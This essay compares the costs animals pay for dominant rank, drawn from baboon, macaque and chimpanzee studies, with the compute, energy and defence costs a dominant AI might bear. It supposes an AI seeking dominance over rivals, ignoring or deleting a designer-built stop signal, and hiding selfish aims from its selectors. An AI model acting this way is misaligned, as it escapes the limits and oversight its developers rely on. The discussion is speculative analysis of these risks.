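# Would a dominant AI pay costs like those of dominant animals?

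## What high rank costs animals

High rank often brings animals stress, lost feeding time, injury or faster ageing. A very capable AI system that came to dominate its rivals might face similar burdens. It would need processing power and electricity, it would have to withstand attacks and keep watch on rivals, and it might have to hold many copies of itself to one plan. Whether it would face such burdens, and whether they would hold it back or only add to its expenses, is an open question. The animal evidence comes mostly from studies of male monkeys and apes, which agree less than popular accounts of the stressed alpha male suggest.

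A dominant animal usually wins contests over resources because others yield to it. Researchers infer rank from many small encounters. Observers of the baboons of Amboseli, in southern Kenya, count a win when one animal shows only submissive behavior and the other shows none. Each month they rank the adults of each sex in the order that leaves the fewest wins by lower-ranked animals over higher-ranked ones. *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons* (Anderson, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure. The top male is called the alpha and the next one down the beta. High rank benefits males, since rank is the best single predictor of how many offspring a male baboon fathers.

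Gaining high rank can be dangerous. In species where males compete hard, fights over rank can end in expulsion from the group, severe injury or death, according to *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins*. Most research on the costs of rank, however, is about keeping a position after winning it.

Researchers usually assess how demanding high rank is by measuring glucocorticoids, hormones such as cortisol that release stored energy under physical or social strain. A short burst helps an animal cope with an emergency, but long exposure to high levels can suppress the immune system. Hunger, exertion and fear can all raise glucocorticoids, so researchers can't tell from a high reading alone what is wrong with the animal. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from that ambiguity.

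### The Amboseli baboons

Researchers have followed individual baboons in Amboseli almost daily since 1971. In *Life at the Top*, Laurence Gesquiere and colleagues (2011) used nine years of that record, covering 125 adult males in five social groups. They measured hormones in 4,543 fecal samples, averaged the readings for each male and month, and examined how the averages varied with rank, adjusting for age, season, temperature and the stability of the hierarchy. According to Princeton University's *High social rank comes at a price, researchers find* (2011), the dataset was five to ten times as large as any previously gathered on a nonhuman primate, in duration and in the number of groups and males.

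Among the Amboseli males, glucocorticoids fell as rank rose, in both stable and unstable months, except in alphas, whose levels were similar to those of males ranked ninth to fourteenth. This did not fit the prevailing hypothesis that high-ranking males have raised glucocorticoids only when the hierarchy is unstable. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported a 10% gap between alphas and their runners-up, which is fairly modest for levels described in the paper's abstract as "much higher". The gap also appeared when the researchers compared the same male in months when he was alpha and months when he was beta, so it cannot be due only to the sort of male that reaches the top.

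Gesquiere's team then compared how alphas and betas lived. Lower-ranking males challenged both at similar rates, and females groomed both about equally often. This counts against a psychological explanation, because frequent challenges are known to cause stress and grooming is known to relieve it. But alphas were more active. They had 17% more hostile encounters than betas and spent 29% more time in consortships, periods in which a male stays with a fertile female and keeps other males away from her.

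A consortship is a form of guarding, which means staying close to a contested resource, or watching it, to keep rivals away. The researchers concluded that the alphas' costs were probably energetic, but alphas did more fighting and more guarding, and the 2011 data did not show which was responsible.

A second study went a long way towards an answer. Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons*, added a thyroid hormone, T3, to the measurements. Social strain hardly affects T3, and a low level is a sign that an animal is burning more energy than it takes in. The study drew on 14 years of behavioural records for 204 males, according to Duke University's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons*. Alphas had glucocorticoid levels 6% above those of the other males, and lower T3 as well. (The 6% compares alphas with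 all other ranks, so it is not a direct repeat of the earlier 10%, which compared them with betas alone.)

The males at the bottom had higher levels of the second hormone, T3, than the high-ranking males just below the alpha, a sign of less energetic strain, but their glucocorticoids were about the same. Something other than a shortage of energy must have kept their glucocorticoids up, and Gesquiere and colleagues thought it was social strain. High and low rank therefore both have costs, but of different kinds.

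Surprisingly, the alphas' burden came from guarding fertile females. Both hormones varied with the time an alpha spent monopolising these females, but neither changed with how often he threatened other males or pushed them around. Susan Alberts, who led the work, suggested to Duke University that clashes between males may be too slight or too brief to register. An established alpha may also rarely need to fight, since a raised eyebrow or a flash of his fangs is enough to send another male off. But BBC Wildlife's *Alpha baboons* explains that a guarding male has to stay alert and chase others away, and he has to keep this up for as long as the female is fertile.

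A male guarding a female also misses meals. If she walks away while he is digging up or prying open food, he abandons it to follow her. *Mate guarding constrains foraging activity of male baboons* reports a comparison of the same wild males in and out of consortships. While consorting, the males fed in significantly shorter bouts. They also travelled shorter distances, about as far as females do, presumably because they followed the female. The researchers thought the two changes together probably lowered the males' energy intake.

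According to the 2025 paper, guarding only "partly explains" the energetic cost of alpha status, so other causes may contribute. The baboon evidence is also correlational, because nobody assigned males to guard more or less. *The costs of extra‐pair behaviours in birds*, a review, describes the closest thing to an experiment. The biologist Jan Komdeur altered the density of neighbouring males around Seychelles warblers, which changed how much males needed to guard. Males that guarded less spent more time foraging and gained body mass. Reduced guarding may not fully explain the gain, since a male with fewer neighbours also has less need to defend his territory.

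### Faster ageing

Hormone levels reflect an animal's condition over days or months. Anderson and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting mark of rank using an "epigenetic clock", a statistical model that estimates age from chemical tags on DNA. They built the clock from the blood of 245 Amboseli baboons, nearly all with birth dates known to within a few days, and then checked which animals had estimated ages above or below their actual ages.

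Male rank predicted how old a baboon looked for its age, but hardship in early life did not, even though it strongly predicts how long female baboons live in Amboseli. Alphas looked on average 10.95 months older than their true age, or 11.5% of a male's expected adult lifespan. The clock's typical error for a male is 0.85 years, or about ten months, so this average is a poor guide to any one alpha.

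The researchers also had repeat samples from 14 males, 13 of whom had changed rank between samples. These males looked older for their age when they ranked higher. One of them climbed from eighteenth place to first in a little over nine months, and his estimated age rose by 2.6 years. Two males' estimated ages fell between samples, and both were among those that had dropped furthest in rank.

Anderson and colleagues are cautious about concluding that high rank itself wears the body out. Male baboons win rank by fighting, and males with more muscle for their age also looked older on the clock. The effect may therefore reflect the physical investment that wins rank rather than a consequence of holding it. Earlier work on the same baboons also suggests this, since differences in gene activity between high- and low-ranking males tend to appear before a male rises in rank. When the researchers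 adjusted rank for body mass in the repeat samples, the link with ageing kept its direction but lost statistical significance, which is hard to interpret with only 14 animals. It is also unclear whether the clock tracks the causes of ageing or some harmless by-product.

A female baboon normally takes the place just below her mother in the hierarchy and does not have to fight for it. Rank had no detectable effect on how old females looked. The harm seems to come from a particular way of gaining and keeping rank, and Anderson and colleagues expect to find it in other animals where status is hard to achieve and brings more offspring, such as red deer stags and female meerkats.

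### Other species and other settings

A male that guards a mate can eat less without running short of energy. Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues (2014), in *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status*, followed alpha and beta males in three groups of wild long-tailed macaques in Sumatra. They recorded each male's activity every minute, tracked his movements by GPS and measured C-peptide in his urine. C-peptide is a by-product of insulin production, and higher levels indicate a better energy balance. Males spent less time feeding and ate less fruit while guarding, but they also climbed less, and their C-peptide levels did not drop. The energy they saved by moving less apparently made up for the food they missed.

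In free-ranging rhesus macaques, by contrast, C-peptide falls over the mating season, and falls more in high-ranking males. Rhesus macaques breed in a strict season and long-tailed macaques do not, so Girard-Buttoz and colleagues suggest that males who may have to guard mates at any time of year are better adapted to keeping their energy in balance. But *Mate guarding constrains foraging activity of male baboons* points out that in species without a fixed season, the costs are spread out in small amounts, which are harder to detect and may still add up over a lifetime to as much as those of a seasonal breeder. A study covering two mating periods, like the one in Sumatra, could miss such costs.

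Fighting affects chimpanzees differently from baboons. For *Single Aggressive Interactions Increase Urinary Glucocorticoid Levels in Wild Male Chimpanzees* (2015), Wittig, Crockford and colleagues collected urine from nine males in Uganda after 14 aggressive incidents and 10 periods of rest. Glucocorticoids averaged 112% of each male's earlier level after aggression and 85% after rest. The rise was greater in higher-ranking males. The researchers found no effect of how long the incident lasted and inferred that anxiety or uncertainty mattered more than exertion, though with so few incidents they could easily have missed a real effect of duration.

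In *The costs of dominance*, Muehlenbein and Watts (2010) tested droppings from a larger sample, 22 adult males in another Ugandan chimpanzee community, but found no link between rank and cortisol. High-ranking males did have more testosterone and more species of parasitic worm. Testosterone can suppress immunity, so the infections may be a cost of rank that a study measuring only stress hormones would miss.

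In some groups, subordinates have higher cortisol than dominants. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels*, measured cortisol in the hair of captive male rhesus macaques, which reflects weeks or months of exposure. Among 11 adults, lower-ranking males tended to have higher cortisol, and subordinates received more severe aggression than dominants. Among 13 adolescents, whose hierarchy was looser, rank and cortisol were unrelated. The adults lived in all-male groups, which do not exist in the wild and may have made their hierarchy unusually harsh.

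The stress associated with low rank can change within a single troop. Low-ranking male baboons in a stable hierarchy normally show signs of chronic stress, including high glucocorticoid levels and high blood pressure. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* describes how this was true of Forest Troop before an outbreak of tuberculosis. In the troop's later, more peaceful years, when high-ranking males seldom attacked those below them, low-ranking males didn't show the usual signs of stress.

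The primatologist Robert Sapolsky has proposed a rule that would explain some of this variation, and Feng and colleagues use it to interpret their own results. The strain falls on dominants when they keep their rank through frequent physical fights, and on subordinates when dominants rely on intimidation. *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, a review, likewise describes a secure position as taking little effort to keep, sometimes little more than eye contact. The Amboseli alphas fit this rule only partly. They also seem to rule mostly by threat, and their hormone levels show no effect from fighting, but what they do with their high rank still strains them.

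Research has not established a general law relating rank to stress in animals. *The Monkey Puzzle*, a systematic review, cites a comparison of ten primate species in which the ratio of subordinates' to dominants' cortisol varied so widely that the researchers found no consistent relationship between rank and stress. *Further integrating social context into comparative and environmental physiology* states that, among animals more broadly, subordinates generally bear more of the burden of social stress.

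Human leaders may be under less strain than the people they lead. *Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress* (Sherman, Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared leaders, including military officers and government officials, with non-leaders. The leaders had lower cortisol and reported less anxiety. A second study found the same difference between more and less powerful leaders, and a greater sense of control explained a significant part of it. HealthDay (2012) noted that the design did not permit firm conclusions. Calmer people may be more likely to become leaders, and this remains possible until someone tracks people as they move up and down the career ladder, as the researchers hoped to do.

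### Tenure and lifespan

Researchers have measured a cost of being alpha in Amboseli, but they have not yet shown that it makes an alpha guard less or lose his place sooner. Two patterns hint that it might. Alphas usually hold the top position for a fairly short time, and they often monopolise females less than their rank would predict, while betas do slightly better than predicted. Gesquiere's 2011 paper raises the possibility that the health effects of high hormone levels explain the shortfall, but it does not test whether the alphas with the highest levels guarded less or fell sooner. A simpler explanation for the short reigns is that rank depends on fighting ability, and males drop in rank after about the age of twelve.

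Similarly, alpha male long-tailed macaques leave some fertile females unguarded even when they could guard them one after another. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues suspected that energy was the constraint, but they found no energy deficit. This could mean that energy isn't what stops these males, or that they stop before a deficit develops.

Top-ranking male baboons may live shorter lives, but the evidence doesn't justify stating this as flatly as Duke University does. *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons* (Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2020) analysed 35 years of records on 277 adult males. A male one standard deviation above the usual rank for his age had about a 13% higher risk of death at any given age, but the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) included no difference in risk. The estimate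 is uncertain partly because male baboons leave home. Only 41 were known to have died, and another 107 disappeared, either dead or gone to another group. Males with stronger grooming bonds with females had about a 28% lower risk of death, a clearer result than the one for rank.

Even if high rank shortens life, natural selection may still favor it. Anderson and colleagues point out that males who can tolerate its harmful effects and stay on top probably father more offspring over their lives.

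Meerkats provide the best evidence that a cost of dominance can make it harder for an animal to keep the benefits of its rank. *Patterns and drivers of female extra-pair mating in wild Kalahari meerkats* reports that a dominant male's weight gain drops by 60% on days when outside males prowl around the group in search of matings. Heavier dominant males lead more of the chases against these intruders and are less likely to lose paternity to them. This suggests that a shortage of energy makes it harder for a male to keep his position, although a light male may simply be a weaker fighter, whatever his reserves.

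## When a cost limits an agent and when it is only paid

Whether a cost limits an agent is a separate question from how large the cost is. An animal can bear a large cost for its rank without changing its behavior, and this may be true of the Amboseli alphas.

A cost limits the holder of a dominant position, whether an animal, a firm, a state or an AI, if it makes the holder take less, stop sooner or lose the position. One test is to imagine the cost gone. If the holder would then take more, carry on for longer or keep a position it would otherwise have lost, the cost was limiting. If the holder would do the same things and just be better off, the cost was only paid. Upkeep, what a holder spends to keep a position it has already won, can be either kind of cost.

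### Four ways a cost can limit

Suppose a landowner fences her fields and patrols them against trespassers. Distant fields are harder to patrol, so she stops adding fields when the next one would cost more to protect than it would yield. This is a limit of diminishing returns. She might instead keep adding fields until years of night patrols ruin her health and a neighbour takes over, in which case accumulated damage has ended her tenure. She might run out of money for fences even though another field would have repaid its cost, which is an exhausted budget. Or she might go home each evening because she feels tired, with money left and no lasting harm done, in which case her tiredness is a stop signal.

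Diminishing returns limit an agent through its choices, so they limit only an agent that weighs what it gains against what it gives up. A budget or a worn-out body limits an agent whether or not it has noticed the problem. A stop signal can take effect long before the budget or the body becomes a limit, but the agent may be able to ignore it.

*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* gives a similar list for mental effort. It collects three explanations for why people reduce their effort or give up during demanding tasks: they run short of energy, more pleasant tasks attract them, or the brain has too few processing units. It adds a fourth, that these units weaken with long use. Shortages of energy and processing units are budget limits, the attraction of other tasks is a matter of returns, and the weakening is a kind of damage. The model treats the four explanations as compatible, and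 a holder could likewise face several limits at once.

### Stress

The stress response is mostly useful, because it readies an animal to run or fight. Physiologists call such adjustment allostasis, meaning stability through change. The response does harm when the body activates it too often, fails to get used to a repeated strain, or doesn't shut the response off afterwards (McEwen, 1998, *Protective and Damaging Effects of Stress Mediators*). The resulting wear and tear is called "allostatic load", which McEwen and Stellar defined as the cost of long exposure to such responses (1993, *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease*).

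The same demand can wear down some bodies but not others. In most people, public speaking raises cortisol at first, but the rise disappears with practice. McEwen reports that in about 10% of people, cortisol rises every time.

Bobba-Alves, Juster and Picard (2022), in *The energetic cost of allostasis and allostatic load*, propose that the damage comes from a competition for energy. A body can convert only so much energy at a time. Energy used to prepare for trouble is not available for growth, maintenance and repair, and over the years the unrepaired damage builds up.

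Some evidence supports the first half of this account, that stress raises energy use. In the experiments that Bobba-Alves and colleagues review, mental stress raised people's energy use by between about 9% and 67%. Abstract puzzles produced the smallest increase, and half an hour of arithmetic mixed with a test of conflicting color words produced the largest. But these tasks were short, and most of the studies tested only men. Rats under mild, unpredictable stress for three weeks used about 12% more energy, which may be closer to the effect of long-term strain. Evidence for the second half, that this energy use leads to lasting harm, comes from cell cultures. *Glucocorticoid effects on the brain* describes human cells that used extra energy for as long as researchers exposed them to glucocorticoids, and that died in growing numbers, though isolated cells are very different from an animal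 with rivals.

Stress would then limit a holder mainly through accumulated damage, which would build up because the energy budget is tight. McEwen notes that in nonhuman primates, hardening of the arteries is more common among dominant males in unstable hierarchies, and also among subordinate females. This is more direct evidence of wear than a hormone reading, but such evidence is scarce in animals. In *The application of allostasis and allostatic load in animal species*, Seeley, Proudfoot and Edes (2022) found 572 publications that used these concepts, of which 63 tried to measure allostatic load. Only six combined several measures into an index, the preferred method in human research, and 25 measured glucocorticoids alone. Studies of a cichlid fish and of blue-fronted Amazon parrots concluded that dominant animals carried the higher load, but both relied on glucocorticoids, which are an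 ambiguous sign of lasting wear.

Whether stress also makes an animal stop seems to depend on the cause of the stress. Wingfield (2005), in *The Concept of Allostasis*, describes two kinds of overload, one in which an animal needs more energy than it can get and one in which it has plenty of energy but lives with social conflict. A shortage of energy triggers an emergency state, in which the animal abandons normal activities such as breeding and concentrates on survival until the crisis has passed. This is a clear case of a limiting cost, because the animal runs out of energy and also gets a signal to stop. Social conflict doesn't trigger this emergency state. Glucocorticoids stay high and disease follows, unless the animal learns to cope or its social situation changes. If baboons fit this scheme, the alphas, whose strain came largely from using energy, have a built-in reason to ease off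 that the lowest-ranking males lack.

### Fatigue and injury

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) explains mental fatigue by the value of other tasks rather than a shortage of energy. Some of the brain's mechanisms can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use. People experience the brain's estimate of this cost as a feeling of effort, which pushes them to put less into the present task. On this account, mental fatigue is a signal to stop because another task may be more worthwhile, and a person can feel it with plenty of energy left.

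Researchers disagree about whether the opportunity cost account is right. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, test it against a standard memory task in which people see a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter a set number of places back. People find the task more effortful as that number grows, and they will give up money or even accept pain to avoid the hardest versions. Yet the best alternative, perhaps daydreaming, is worth the same whether the match is two places back or three. The account can explain the difference if the harder version leaves less room for daydreaming during the task, but Otto and colleagues worry that an account this flexible rules out too little.

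Physical effort is harder for it to explain. In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) imagine someone cycling up a steep hill to a party. The cyclist learns that good friends will be there, and then that Beyoncé has turned up. Staying at the bottom is now a much worse option than climbing, but the climb still feels hard. They argue that effort is the experience of resisting a signal such as fatigue, hunger or pain, whatever that signal tracks. If so, people feel effort precisely when they keep going despite a signal to stop.

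Fatigue may also protect the brain from harm. *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2025), a seminar announcement from the French research organisation CNRS, attributes mental fatigue to potentially toxic by-products that build up during hard thinking and make further self-control harder. A fatigued person may not feel tired or perform worse. The more reliable sign is a shift towards choosing immediate rewards that require no effort. Fatigue could both limit this build-up and prevent wasted opportunities, as Kurzban and Myers propose.

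Some limits that look like energy shortages may instead reflect how the body regulates its energy use. Otto and colleagues cite experiments on flies and mice in which researchers artificially lifted a limit on the energy supply of cells in memory circuits, and long-term memory improved. The animals' brains had apparently been working below their capacity. There may be good reasons for that, and better memory in a laboratory does not show that a wild animal would benefit. Still, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether an animal has run out of energy or is holding some back.

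Injury is the most direct form of accumulated damage, and a severe one can end a dominant animal's tenure in a single fight. Recovering from injury also takes energy. Bobba-Alves and colleagues point out that healing wounds and fighting infection use more energy than preparing for a threat, so a stress response that uses a lot of energy can still save energy in the long run. Pain signals an injured animal to stop, prompting it to pull away or keep still depending on where the pain comes from. Like fatigue, pain can fail to stop an animal, and the body sometimes suppresses it. Holton and Holton mention that danger can block pain even in a seriously injured person, apparently as an adaptation. A fighting animal may therefore lose this protection when it is doing itself the most harm.

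### What a machine could have without feeling anything

All four limits could apply to a machine that feels nothing. Diminishing returns require only that the machine compare gains with costs. A budget requires only a finite supply of electricity or compute, the processing capacity an AI runs on. Damage can accumulate as parts wear out or break. But a machine's operators can replace a part using money and labour that the machine was not drawing on, so readiness need not compete with repair as it does in a body.

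Opportunity cost applies especially well to machines. According to the CNRS announcement, a computer can play chess for as long as it has power. It doesn't tire, but while its chips are working on chess, they are not working on anything else. The calculation that Kurzban and Myers describe therefore makes sense for a computer, and ordinary operating systems already do something like it when choosing which program to run next. The software can act on the result directly, without needing a feeling to convey it.

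The brain's bottleneck may be harder to widen than a computer's. Otto and colleagues consider why the brain does not have several independent control systems, which might compete for time and energy and produce disorganised behavior. Sharing one set of representations across tasks helps a brain to learn and generalise, but it causes interference when the brain attempts two similar tasks at once. An AI could face the same interference within a single network. It could also run separate tasks on separate hardware, which a brain can't do, so more compute would partly relieve the bottleneck.

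A machine could also have the useful part of the stress response. An AI that expects an attack can hold some capacity in reserve. It can't use that capacity for other work, even if the attack never comes, just as a body uses energy on a false alarm. This doesn't require fear, and it doesn't have to cause the wear that stress causes, unless the reserve uses resources the AI needs for its own maintenance.

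An AI has a stop signal only if somebody builds it in or training produces it. Many processors slow down when they overheat, roughly as a runner slows down when tired, because engineers built in that response to prevent a known kind of damage. The hardware has no comparable response to a long contest with rivals. If Wingfield is right, even animals seem to lack one for social conflict.

Designers, unlike evolution, could give an AI a signal to stop at a point unrelated to any harm to the AI, such as when it controls a certain share of a market. But the AI might still ignore the signal, just as Holton and Holton describe people finishing their errands with a pounding headache because the errands matter to them. An AI that could rewrite its own software might go further and remove the signal. The limit would last only if the AI did not want to remove it or other agents could prevent it from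 doing so.

### A holder guarding a resource

A small model defines more exactly the difference between a cost that limits an agent and one that is only paid. The agent holds a share x of some resource, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The whole resource is worth 10, so the agent gains 10x. Guarding that share costs 10x²/k, where k is the agent's capability. Because x is squared, each additional slice costs more to guard than the one before. A higher k lowers the cost of guarding any share.

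The holder chooses its share, x, to maximize its gain minus its cost, 10x − 10x²/k. As x increases, the gain rises by 10 per unit and the cost by 20x/k per unit. These rates are equal at x = k/2, so the holder expands to that point. At k = 2 it keeps everything (x = 1), and its share can't grow further.

| Capability (k) | Share kept | Gain | Guarding cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
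| 1 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 100% | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

As capability (k) grows, spending first rises, because the holder takes more, and then falls, because nothing is left to take and guarding the same share takes less spending. Spending peaks at k = 2, and from that point on the cost no longer limits the holder. A holder with k = 1 and a holder with k = 4 both spend 2.5, but if guarding were free, the weaker one would double its share and the stronger one's would stay the same. Spending alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how constrained a holder is.

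The result depends heavily on the resource being finite. If there were always more to take on the same terms, the holder would keep expanding to k/2. At k = 10, it would hold five times the original resource, spend 25 on guarding it, and still face diminishing returns. A dominant AI that kept finding new things worth having might be in this position. The model also leaves out rivals that respond to what the holder does, and its cost formula was chosen for convenience.

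The other limits behave differently in the same model. A budget of 3, for example, limits only holders of middling capability, from k = 1.2 to about k = 3.3. At k = 2, the holder would like to spend 5, and with 3 it can keep only about 77% of the resource. The budget makes no difference at k = 1, where the holder wants to spend 2.5, or at k = 10, where it needs only 1.

Now suppose there is no budget, but each unit of spending wears the holder down. The holder fails after 20 units of wear and does not plan for this. At k = 1 it lasts eight rounds. At k = 2 it keeps everything but lasts only four rounds, and at k = 10 it keeps everything and lasts twenty. As capability rises, the holder's tenure therefore shortens at first and then lengthens.

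By contrast, a stop signal tied to the share itself, such as one that makes the holder stop at 40% of the resource, limits every holder with k above 0.8, however capable. More efficient guarding does not weaken this limit. The holder could weaken it by tampering with the signal, and the ability to do so might well grow with capability, but the model does not include this.

### An agent that wants dominance for its own sake

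The holder in the model wants the resource and treats guarding it as a cost, but some agents may want the dominant position itself. In *Three Notions of “Power”*, John Wentworth suggests that people treat dominance roughly as an end in itself. One of his examples is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more. Wentworth uses the case to separate dominance from bargaining power. It can also illustrate a ruler paying for submission, although the gifts may also have had other purposes, such as keeping peace on the borders.

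Such an agent can spend much more on guarding a resource than the resource yields, because diminishing returns in resources no longer limit it. For example, a holder with k = 0.5 might value full possession at 40, with 10 coming from the resource and 30 from the satisfaction of having all of it. It will keep everything and spend 20 each round to protect something that yields 10.

But the weak holder loses 10 every round, so it can continue only while its reserves last, and damage can still end its tenure. The objection is right about one kind of limit but doesn't affect the others, at least for a holder this weak. In the model, the desire for dominance makes no difference for a holder with k = 10, because that holder already keeps everything at a cost of 1.

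Whether an AI would want dominance for its own sake is disputed. Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among AI systems amounts to natural selection and will favor selfish, dominance-seeking ones. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the result of selection depends on who does the selecting. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by controlling which ones reproduce, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. As long as people make those decisions, AI evolution resembles domestication, and there is no reason to expect a drive for dominance by default.

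Boudry and Friederich allow large exceptions to this. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that something like animal drives could appear. A system that already had selfish aims might also hide them from the people selecting it. They answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to an argument from natural selection, but it is less reassuring about a system that acquired selfish aims in some other way.

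Boudry and Friederich also set aside the instrumental convergence argument, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power and resources. This is probably the more common reason to expect a power-seeking AI. The motive matters a good deal to the question of costs, though, because an AI that wants power as a means gets diminishing returns from it and has a reason to stop when more power costs more than it contributes to the goal. If the goal is demanding enough, that point could be very far off.

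### Whether rank applies to AI at all

A more basic objection is that dominant rank may be the wrong concept for AI. Animals form consistent rankings, so if Bob backs down from Alice and Carol backs down from Bob, Carol will usually back down from Alice too. Wentworth thinks this simple system evolved to spare animals with limited cognitive abilities from fights, and doubts that more capable agents would rely on it much. Their power would depend more on what they could get by trade or do for themselves. In 1774, the English farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite his authority and wealth.

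A commenter on the essay objects that backing down is only a symptom of dominance, which is the ability to make credible threats. The commenter argues that this ability underlies defense, law and taxation, and that AI systems would need it as much as people do. Wentworth answers that a power with a monopoly on violence need not have a hierarchy beneath it, since it could enforce property rights and contracts and leave everything else to trade. Wentworth also argues that large hierarchies work badly because decisions pile up at the top, as they do in big companies. Much of the disagreement is about how easily AI systems could coordinate without dominance, and the human examples on both sides do not settle that.

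The objection is weaker against a question about costs than against a prediction about behavior. An agent can hold a dominant position whether others yield to it from instinct, because of a threat or in return for payment. At Amboseli, the alpha males' strain came from guarding females, not from threatening other males. An AI outside any ranking would still have to protect its chips and electricity supply if other agents wanted them.

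If Wentworth is right about what ranking is for, however, an agent without it loses a way to avoid fights. A baboon can replace a fight with a threat only because his rival is disposed to leave. Rivals without that disposition would need some other reason to yield. If AI systems could bargain easily and reliably, that could give them one, and their contests might then cost less than those among animals. Without such bargaining, each dispute might require a real demonstration of force, and dominance could cost an AI more than it costs a baboon. Another commenter on the essay argues that dominating others takes so much time and energy that people abandon it as soon as something more efficient is available. An AI that reasoned this way would give up a dominant position once trade became more efficient, long before the costs wore it out.

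## Compute and energy compared with a body's energy budget

An alpha male baboon eats less while he is guarding a female, and a dominant AI with anything to defend would face a similar trade-off with compute. Chips that are checking messages for attacks or predicting a rival's next move can't at the same time train a better version of the AI or do work that customers pay for.

Some guarding animals, such as the long-tailed macaques of Sumatra, make up for lost food by moving less. An AI could save little this way, because most of the cost of compute is in the equipment. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The proportions are similar for a single chip. The H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, sold for about $30,000, according to *Limits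 to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Five years of electricity at full power cost about $3,000, which is the most an AI could save by leaving the chip idle for that time.

Animals also have an advantage over machines in their stored energy. A baboon can live off his fat for a while when he runs short of energy, but a chip stops as soon as it loses power. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes AI data centres whose load repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Operators are installing batteries to handle these swings, but few sites could run on batteries through weeks of shortage.

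### Guard or invest

An adult baboon has only one body however much he eats, whereas an AI's owner can buy more compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is roughly a 90-fold rise in the annual rate. But investors and customers paid for it, and an AI acting for itself would need an income or control over someone else's.

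An AI can use compute to gain more compute, so the loss from diverting some of it compounds. Suppose an AI's compute grows by 50% a year when it reinvests everything. If it diverts a fifth to defence, it has four-fifths left to invest, and growth falls to 40%. After ten years, the AI without defence has about 58 times its original compute (1.5¹⁰), and the AI with defence has about half as much, 29 times its original compute (1.4¹⁰). The AI with defence reaches 58 times about two years later.

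Those two years matter if a rival is growing too. Suppose a holder starts with twice its rival's compute and uses a fifth of its compute for defence, while the rival uses none. After ten years the two have equal compute, so defence has eliminated the holder's lead. Without such a rival, defence still limits the holder in the strict sense, because the holder would otherwise have twice as much compute. But the limit is weak, since the holder has still grown 29-fold.

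The faster compute grows, the more future compute is lost by diverting a given share to defence. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If all of that growth came from reinvestment, diverting a fifth to defence would reduce it to 3.4-fold a year. After a little over four years, spending would be half what it would have been otherwise.

The calculation omits the losses that defence prevents. If the undefended AI lost half its compute to a single attack at any point in the ten years, and then resumed its growth, it would end with as much compute as the defended one. At these rates, an AI ends the decade with more compute if its defence prevents more than one such loss.

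### Wear and replacement

Chips fail often, but their failures usually waste little training time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them related to hardware. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, that is about nine interruptions a day. The job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training.

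Faulty memory was the most common cause, at 23%. Other interruptions, such as those from software bugs and maintenance, had little to do with wear. Engineers can keep spare GPUs on standby to replace the ones that fail, and many failures don't require a replacement. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, a restart could resolve 73% of failures.

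Failures waste a larger share of computing time as a system grows. In most large-scale training, all the GPUs work in step, so when one fails, they all return to the last saved copy of the model. Meta's engineers found that at 100,000 GPUs, a failure would occur every 18 minutes and recovery could take 10, leaving only 44% of the time for training. On those figures, roughly tripling the number of GPUs raises useful work by a little over 40%.

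To reduce these losses, the engineers divided the GPUs into groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups regularly combine their training updates. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, then copies the current state of the model from a healthy group. This cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. Tripling the chips now yields about 2.6 times the work, so the change removed most of the sharply diminishing returns that came with size.

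A chip that stops working is easier to deal with than one that keeps running and returns wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

A chip's wear depends on its workload, not its owner's rank, although the evidence on workload is thin. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that intensive training can expose hidden defects in marginal chips that would probably have passed the manufacturer's tests, but this concerns flaws present from the start more than gradual wear. Animals are similar in part, since the strain on alpha baboons also depended on what they did, which was guarding. If holding a dominant position kept an AI's chips busier, they would presumably wear out sooner. But worn chips can be replaced with undamaged ones, whereas a baboon keeps the same body for life.

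### Falling prices

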